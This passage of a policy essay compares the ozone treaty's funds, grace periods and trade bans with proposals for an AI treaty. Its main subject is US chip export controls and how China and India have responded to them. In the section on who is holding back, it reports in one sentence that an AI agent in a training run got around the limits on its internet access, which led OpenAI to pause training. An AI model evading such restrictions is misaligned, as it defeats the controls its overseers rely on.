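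Guterres later named a sum, calling for a $3 billion fund at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). According to UN India, he said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue and warned that without investment many countries would be "logged out of the AI age". The figure is a target and doesn't show how much anyone will pay.

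Adjusted for inflation, $3 billion is about five times the $240 million that the ozone fund could spend in its first three years, but AI hardware is expensive. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so $3 billion would have bought about 96,000 of them, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. Divided equally among 130 developing countries, that is about 740 each.

A country with 740 H100s would have too few to compete with the leading companies, but more than enough to worry the people who want a limit, because it could reach 10²⁴ operations in about sixteen days. The ozone fund paid countries to get rid of the chemicals that the treaty controlled, whereas a fund for computing capacity would give them more of what an AI treaty would control. The chips would have to go into monitored facilities, so the receiving country would have less control over them than it might have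 hoped.

The UN's fund is also separate from any promise of restraint. Developing countries could get money from the ozone fund only by joining the treaty, and the promise of that money helped to bring in China and India. Guterres wants to include poorer countries in AI, not to pay them for accepting limits on it. Contributions to his fund would be voluntary, an arrangement that the United States wanted for the ozone fund in London but the other delegations refused. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) comes closer to a bargain. It proposes an "AI Capacity and Access Framework" as one of six results of the UN's talks on AI, and proposes linking governance to fair access. However, no country would lose trade by turning it down.

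A grace period and a fund would do little for China. Its companies already train large models, and $3 billion shared among more than a hundred countries would hardly change its plans. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the members of the Executive Council would pay the running costs, which would make China one of the first two donors, whereas in 1990 it was asking to receive money.

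**Safe access.** The third possibility is to pay for the use of AI that others have built. It's the most promising of the three because it offers something like a substitute. Someone who bought a refrigerator cared whether it kept food cold, not whether it contained CFC-12 or HFC-134a. Similarly, a hospital in Bihar that wants help reading X-rays may not care who trained the model or where it runs. If most of the benefits of AI come from using it, a country could give up training the largest models and lose fairly little.

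Several of the proposals rely on this idea, known in the field as benefit sharing. Trager and colleagues want an international body to share safe AI technology and widen access to its benefits. Scher and colleagues list access to AI infrastructure among the rewards for joining. Early in their plan, countries would pool resources so that each could benefit without a complete programme of its own. An access fund would also be fairly easy to budget for, since computing time and subscriptions have prices.

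But HFC-134a was a new product that did the same job as the CFCs it replaced. Access to existing models would give a country what AI can do now, while agreeing to a halt mainly means giving up what later models might have done. If the halt lasted for decades, as Scher and colleagues think it might, that could be most of AI's value. Every other country would give it up too, which makes the sacrifice fairer but doesn't reduce it. For a government that wants to be ahead of its rivals in AI, shared access isn't a substitute.

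Access to AI can also end suddenly. In 1990 Maneka Gandhi refused to sign anything that would leave India buying substitutes from the North. Buyers would at least have kept the chemicals they had paid for, whereas a company that rents a model from a foreign supplier loses it when the supplier stops the service. Owning the chips might not help, because one of the monitoring methods in the draft would let the Executive Council switch them off remotely. India could partly protect itself by keeping copies of published models and running them on its own machines, but it would still need permission to replace the machines when they wore out.

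## Rivalry over AI and the Chinese and Indian view of chip controls

Agreements like these exist only on paper, but the American controls on AI chips are already in force, and Chinese officials have attacked them in harsher language than they seem to have used about CFCs. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the latest rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026*, 2026). Long-arm jurisdiction means applying one country's law to companies in another.

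CFCs had little military value and added little to a country's overall power. A country that couldn't buy them could make them, and the states that restricted them were giving them up too. If these reasons explain why the trade ban never looked like containment, AI chips should differ from CFCs on most of them.

### American controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export licensing office, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, then made weaker versions for Chinese buyers, the A800 and H800. The government restricted those too a year later, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast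 Asia* (2026).

| Date | What the American government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell China advanced AI chips and equipment for making them |
| October 2023 | Added weaker chips, and sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad |
| December 2024 | Tightened the rules on chip-making equipment and on foreign goods made with American technology |
| January 2025 | Announced the "diffusion rule", which limited AI chips for most of the world |
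| April 2025 | Restricted the H20, another weaker Nvidia chip for China, but relented in July |
| May 2025 | Said it would not enforce the diffusion rule |
| December 2025 | Agreed to let approved Chinese companies buy the H200, a stronger chip |
| January 2026 | Began to judge H200 applications case by case |
| May 2026 | Confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed licences |
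| November 2026 | Restricted the renting of computing power to Chinese companies, and repealed the diffusion rule |

The H200 computes about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. Until the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), US officials' default was to refuse to license it for China. Chinese companies sought 3.4 million H200s and similar AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the US government approved 879,000, according to figures that a committee of Congress released on 19 November and Outlook India reported in *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). That is roughly nine times as many chips as the UN's proposed $3 billion fund could have bought.

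Few of the chips seem to have arrived. In July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very small. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October, which would be about 80,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. It then stopped shipping them, and its interim chief executive did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

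Under the earlier rules, a Chinese company that could not buy chips could rent them in a data centre in Malaysia. The rule of 16 November 2026 addresses this gap by requiring a licence from anyone who supplies chips to a data centre knowing that the data centre gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer's headquarters are in the United States.

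The American threshold is far too high to stop the training runs that worry Scher and colleagues, since 750 H100s could pass their proposed training limit in about sixteen days. It makes more sense as a way to keep Chinese companies from renting as much computing power as American companies use.

### Military value and national power

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Such an agreement, which nobody proposed for refrigerants, suggests that both governments expected their armed forces to rely on AI.

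It is harder to say which chips an army would use. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, and together they account for 272,000 of the 879,000 approved chips. But BYD mainly makes cars, and Tencent is best known for messaging and games. In 1992 the State Department refused to distinguish between peaceful and military uses of India's rocket engines. The November rule attempts a distinction by exempting computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. The same chips could train a different model the next day, so the exemption depends on somebody checking how they are used.

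CFCs also had military uses but did not become an object of rivalry. The bigger difference is how much AI could add to a country's overall power. In September 2022, three weeks before the first chip rule, Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips. The Trump administration has dropped much of Biden's policy but kept this aim. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes the ban on selling China the best chips as an effort "to maintain an edge".

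Trump's own comments are the clearest evidence that the controls are meant at least partly to keep the United States ahead. In an interview that week, he suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200, in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced (relayed in HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). A Blackwell chip will be just as powerful in 2029 as it is now, so if the only worry were what someone could do with one, the release of a better chip would be little reason to allow sales. Waiting until then makes more sense if the aim is to keep a lead.

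This is nearly the reverse of the Montreal Protocol's grace period, which let developing countries keep using CFCs while rich countries gave them up. China would get a chip after American companies had moved on to something better. When a reporter asked on 23 November whether Beijing was in talks to buy less advanced chips, Guo said only that China had already made its position clear, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*.

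Grieco's formula for relative gains, U = V − k(W − V), may also help to explain the 25% charge that the American government put on H200 sales. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sale brings the United States 4 and China 7, and that k is 2. The sale is worth 4 − 6 = −2 to Washington, which refuses it. If a fee moves 1 from China to the United States, the gains become 5 and 6, the sale is worth 5 − 2 = 3, and it goes ahead. (The government may simply have wanted the money.)

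### A shortage that is hard to fix

China overcame its shortage of CFCs within a few years, but advanced chips are much harder to make. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's chips, using machines that come largely from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. ABC News reports that a bill in the US Senate would compel the Dutch and the Japanese to match American restrictions on Chinese chip makers.

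China imported a record $135 billion of semiconductors in the first quarter of 2026, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026), which takes this as a sign that China still relies on foreign-made advanced chips. Many of those imports were probably ordinary chips for phones and other goods that China exports, so the figure overstates China's dependence on foreign chips for AI.

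Yet the Chinese government has been turning away chips that the US government was willing to let it buy. AsiaOne reports that Beijing restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology, and that around 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong because it would not approve large-scale imports. That number looks too high, because at $30,000 each the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times what Nvidia said it sold to China in the quarter. But it would be strange for a country short of computing power to refuse even a tenth as many.

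China has supported its own chip makers, its companies have rented computing power in South-East Asia, and its officials have kept out licensed American chips. A government that fears containment would be likely to behave this way. China did almost the opposite with CFCs, accepting foreign money and equipment to close its own plants.

China might also have kept foreign chips out to protect its own manufacturers from a better product, whatever it thought of the seller's motives. It was subsidising its chip industry years before the controls of October 2022. But the controls surely made it easier to argue for self-sufficiency in Beijing, since an official who relied on Nvidia's H20 in early 2025 would have lost his supply in April.

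### Who is holding back

The states that banned CFC sales to outsiders had to give up CFCs themselves, but American companies still buy as many AI chips as they can get.

Some American developers did hold back in 2026. OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks in August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in a training run got around the limits on its internet access (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). That month, Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the industry to coordinate and for governments to cooperate. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed.

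President Trump rejected the idea of slowing AI down, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) gives his reason, that new guardrails might cause the United States to lose its lead.

When Du Pont backed limits on CFCs in September 1986, the American government followed within three months. Forty years later, leading AI companies called for restraint and their government refused. The AI companies' support may be less dependable than Du Pont's, because Du Pont was developing substitutes to sell and they have nothing comparable. A Chinese official would also have little reason to treat a company's pause as American restraint. OpenAI paused because of problems with its own models, can resume when it chooses, and keeps its chips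 in the meantime.

### What Chinese officials object to

Chinese statements on the chip rules contain all three complaints that a government might make about a trade restriction, sometimes within one sentence.

Complaints of unfairness are common. On 12 November 2026 Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, called American lists of restricted companies discriminatory, according to 每经网's *外交部：坚决反对美方泛化国家安全概念 无理打压中国机构* (2026). Five days later the commerce ministry said that the new American rule undermined "market rules and the international economic and trade order", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry asked the United States to return to settling differences by consultation, and threatened countermeasures if it didn't.

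Guo's charge of "typical economic coercion" fits the remote-access rule poorly. Coercing a state means getting it to do something, but the rule requires Malaysian and Singaporean data centres to identify their customers and requires nothing of the Chinese government. If China can't end a restriction by complying, "containment" would be the more natural charge.

Guo came close to making it. In the ministry's English transcript, he said that the Americans were using export controls to "go after China's high-tech industry". Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes him as accusing them of "unjustifiably suppressing" its development. Xinhua's wording is stronger, but the difference may be due only to translation. Mao used a similar Chinese phrase, 无理打压 ("suppressing without justification"), about American treatment of Chinese organisations.

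In March 2023, five months after the first chip rule, Xi Jinping told a meeting of political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were containing, encircling and suppressing China on every side. He was talking about American policy in general, not only chips, but no similar public accusation survives from the ozone talks.

The spokesmen's wording is a little less definite than Xi's. Guo complained that the rule went against "common understandings" between the two governments. His complaint assumes that the United States might have kept to them, so he was treating American policy as open to negotiation. China also uses export controls itself. In June 2026 it put ten American entities on its export-control list in retaliation for the Pentagon's list, according to its commerce ministry, MOFCOM (2026). It has also restricted sales of the rare-earth minerals that many industries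 need.

Xi met Trump two days after Guo's remarks. *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (HeadTopics, 2026) points out that the Chinese government's account of the meeting did not mention chip controls. A historian who had only that account might conclude that China did not feel strongly about the controls. This is a reason to be somewhat more cautious in interpreting China's silence on CFCs in 1991, when its diplomats also had good reasons to be tactful.

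### What Washington has been willing to trade

If containment means limiting a rival whatever it agrees to, Xi's charge is only partly right, because the American government has bargained over some of its controls. In November 2025, during a trade truce with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that had extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. The H200 decision also followed a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia. Trump has put off tougher limits, and told reporters on 16 November that he didn't think you would want to insult China just before visiting it.

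A strategist trying to weaken China would probably not approve 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, and members of Congress who want a harder line are unhappy about the approval. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, said the controversy surrounding Jensen Huang had driven the November rule.

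But the bargaining has been about older chips and the details of enforcement. Neither Biden nor Trump has offered China the newest chips in return for anything. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, repeated after the Shenzhen summit that the United States would restrict their sale, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The policy on those chips, and on the machines that make them, looks like limited containment, in which China can get somewhat closer to the frontier by making concessions but can't catch up that way.

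### India and the diffusion rule

The United States doesn't regard India as a rival and has treated it quite differently from China. The diffusion rule, announced on 13 January 2025 in the last week of Biden's presidency, covered advanced chips and the internal settings, or weights, of some closed AI models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen friendly countries, which Policy Risk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains* lists, could buy chips fairly freely. China and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none. India was in the large middle group and had a chip allocation for 2025–27.

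The allocation was about 50,000 H100s per country, regardless of size. India, with 1.4 billion people, could have about 36 chips per million people, while Singapore could have over 8,000. The Montreal Protocol's ceiling of 0.3 kg per person had favoured populous countries, whereas this rule favoured small ones. However, small orders, up to the equivalent of about 1,700 chips, were exempt, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, and approved American cloud companies could build data centres in India outside the national allocation. The 10,000 processors in India's national AI programme would have fitted easily within the allocation.

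India had reason to resent the ranking, because in the late 1980s the United States had refused to sell it the Cray supercomputer it wanted and offered a weaker one under supervision. India then started a programme to build its own. Even so, the Indian government doesn't seem to have called the diffusion rule an attempt to hold it back. This isn't strong evidence of what the government thought, since the rule lasted four months and India was negotiating over trade with Washington for most of that time.

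India bargained. In February 2025 Narendra Modi and Trump agreed on a technology partnership that included a plan for building American AI infrastructure in India. That December the United States launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that promise to cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals to finished chips. India was not among the first members, which caused some embarrassment at home, and it joined in February 2026. The group's declaration doesn't guarantee India any chips, but it gives India a place inside the group, which India also sought in the ozone treaty and, much later, in the missile regime.

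The licence requirement of November 2026 then applied to Brazil and four of India's Asian competitors for data centres, but not to India. Investing News Network reports that Nvidia has put orders from those four on hold. India's position isn't secure, because the rule allows the American government to add countries. So far India has complained about its rank, and better terms have been enough to resolve the complaint.

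### Controls that came before a treaty

The Montreal Protocol included a ban on selling CFCs to outsiders from the beginning, and before then no government had been refusing to sell CFCs to China for its own reasons. An AI treaty would come after several years of American chip controls, which China's leader has said are meant to contain China.

The history would also weaken the threat. In the earlier example based on Barrett's work, the last holdout gets 9 outside the treaty under a trade ban and 14 inside, of which 9 comes from trade. If the other nine countries had already stopped trading with it before they wrote the treaty, a ban on outsiders would take nothing more from it. If the old controls also stayed in force after it joined, it would get only 14 − 9 = 5 inside, so it would stay out.

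This could easily happen, because joining an AI treaty would not by itself lift the American controls. They apply to companies headquartered in "Country Group D:5", the countries under an American arms embargo, and to their subsidiaries anywhere, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). China has been under such an embargo since 1989. It could accept every inspection in the draft by Scher and colleagues and still be in the group, unless the United States changed its rules. The draft's presumption that members may buy chips from each other is meant to solve this problem, but the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues does not solve it.

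Access to chips would also be hard to classify as a threat or an offer. Giving China chips in return for joining is an offer compared with what it can buy today. It looks more like a threat if the baseline is ordinary trade before October 2022, because China would have to join to regain access that the United States took away. Nozick would let China choose the baseline, and it would presumably choose the earlier one.

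### The talks of autumn 2026

Even so, the United States and China are talking about the dangers of AI. After a summit in Washington in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders prefer this term to "artificial intelligence". On 10 November Bessent said that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

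The Shenzhen summit then produced the understanding on military decisions and an agreement on "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Few details are public, and much of what is known about the military understanding comes from a CNBC interview with Bessent. The Chinese account, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), is vaguer, reporting that Xi said AI must always remain under human control. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December.

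The American rule on remote access took effect on the day they met in Shenzhen. Similarly, China joined the Protocol in June 1991, two days before Washington announced sanctions over missiles, so a dispute about strategic goods need not prevent cooperation on something else. This time, however, the dispute and the talks are both about AI. The talks have also been easy so far because neither side has had to give anything up. A warning channel requires almost no concessions, and nobody has yet asked either country to train smaller models.

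### Whether a joint agreement would look different

A supporter of an AI treaty could reply that China objects to rules that one country writes for its own advantage. If Washington and Beijing wrote an agreement together, with the same limits for both and clear terms for other countries to join, Beijing would have little reason to treat it like the present chip controls.

China's proposals partly support this reply. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of October 2023, published a day after America announced its second round of chip rules, opposed exclusive groups and unilateral coercive measures that keep other countries from developing AI. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Mao Ning said in June 2026 that AI should not be the preserve of major countries or become "an arena of confrontation", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of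 major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). The next month Xi spoke in Shanghai about building a "just and equitable" system of governance, a speech introduced in the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026).

None of these statements rules out limits that countries agree on together. But a country under another's controls will naturally prefer rules that need its consent, and the proposals are more about access than restraint. China's record on chemical weapons is better evidence of whether it would accept agreed limits, because it joined the treaty, including its trade restrictions, while objecting to the Australia Group.

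The hard part for China would be trusting the United States to lift the old controls. In the numbers above, China gets 9 outside the treaty, 14 if it joins and the controls are lifted, and 5 if it joins and they stay. If p is the chance that they are lifted, joining is worthwhile when 14p + 5(1 − p) is more than 9, so p must be above 4/9, or about 44%. A Chinese official looking at the past two years might well put it lower. The United States restricted the H20 and then released it. It also approved the H200, but Nvidia then stopped shipping it. Some senators want Congress to review each licence, which would let it block sales that a president had promised.

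The negotiators could raise p by making the exchange immediate. If chips arrived at the same time as inspectors, China would not have to rely on what a later Congress might do. The negotiators would also need the United States to accept the same limit on its own training runs, since a treaty that let American companies carry on would repeat the arrangement that India has always rejected in nuclear weapons. Under those terms, a joint agreement would probably look different to Beijing. But such an agreement doesn't look close, because Trump has refused to slow American companies down and Washington has been least willing to trade its lead in chips.

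A treaty that satisfied China could make India suspicious instead. If the United States and China wrote the limits, ran the inspections and decided who could buy chips, the two countries with the most advanced AI would be telling everyone else to stop. Indian members of parliament objected at length to that sort of arrangement in 1992, when China was not one of the countries running it.
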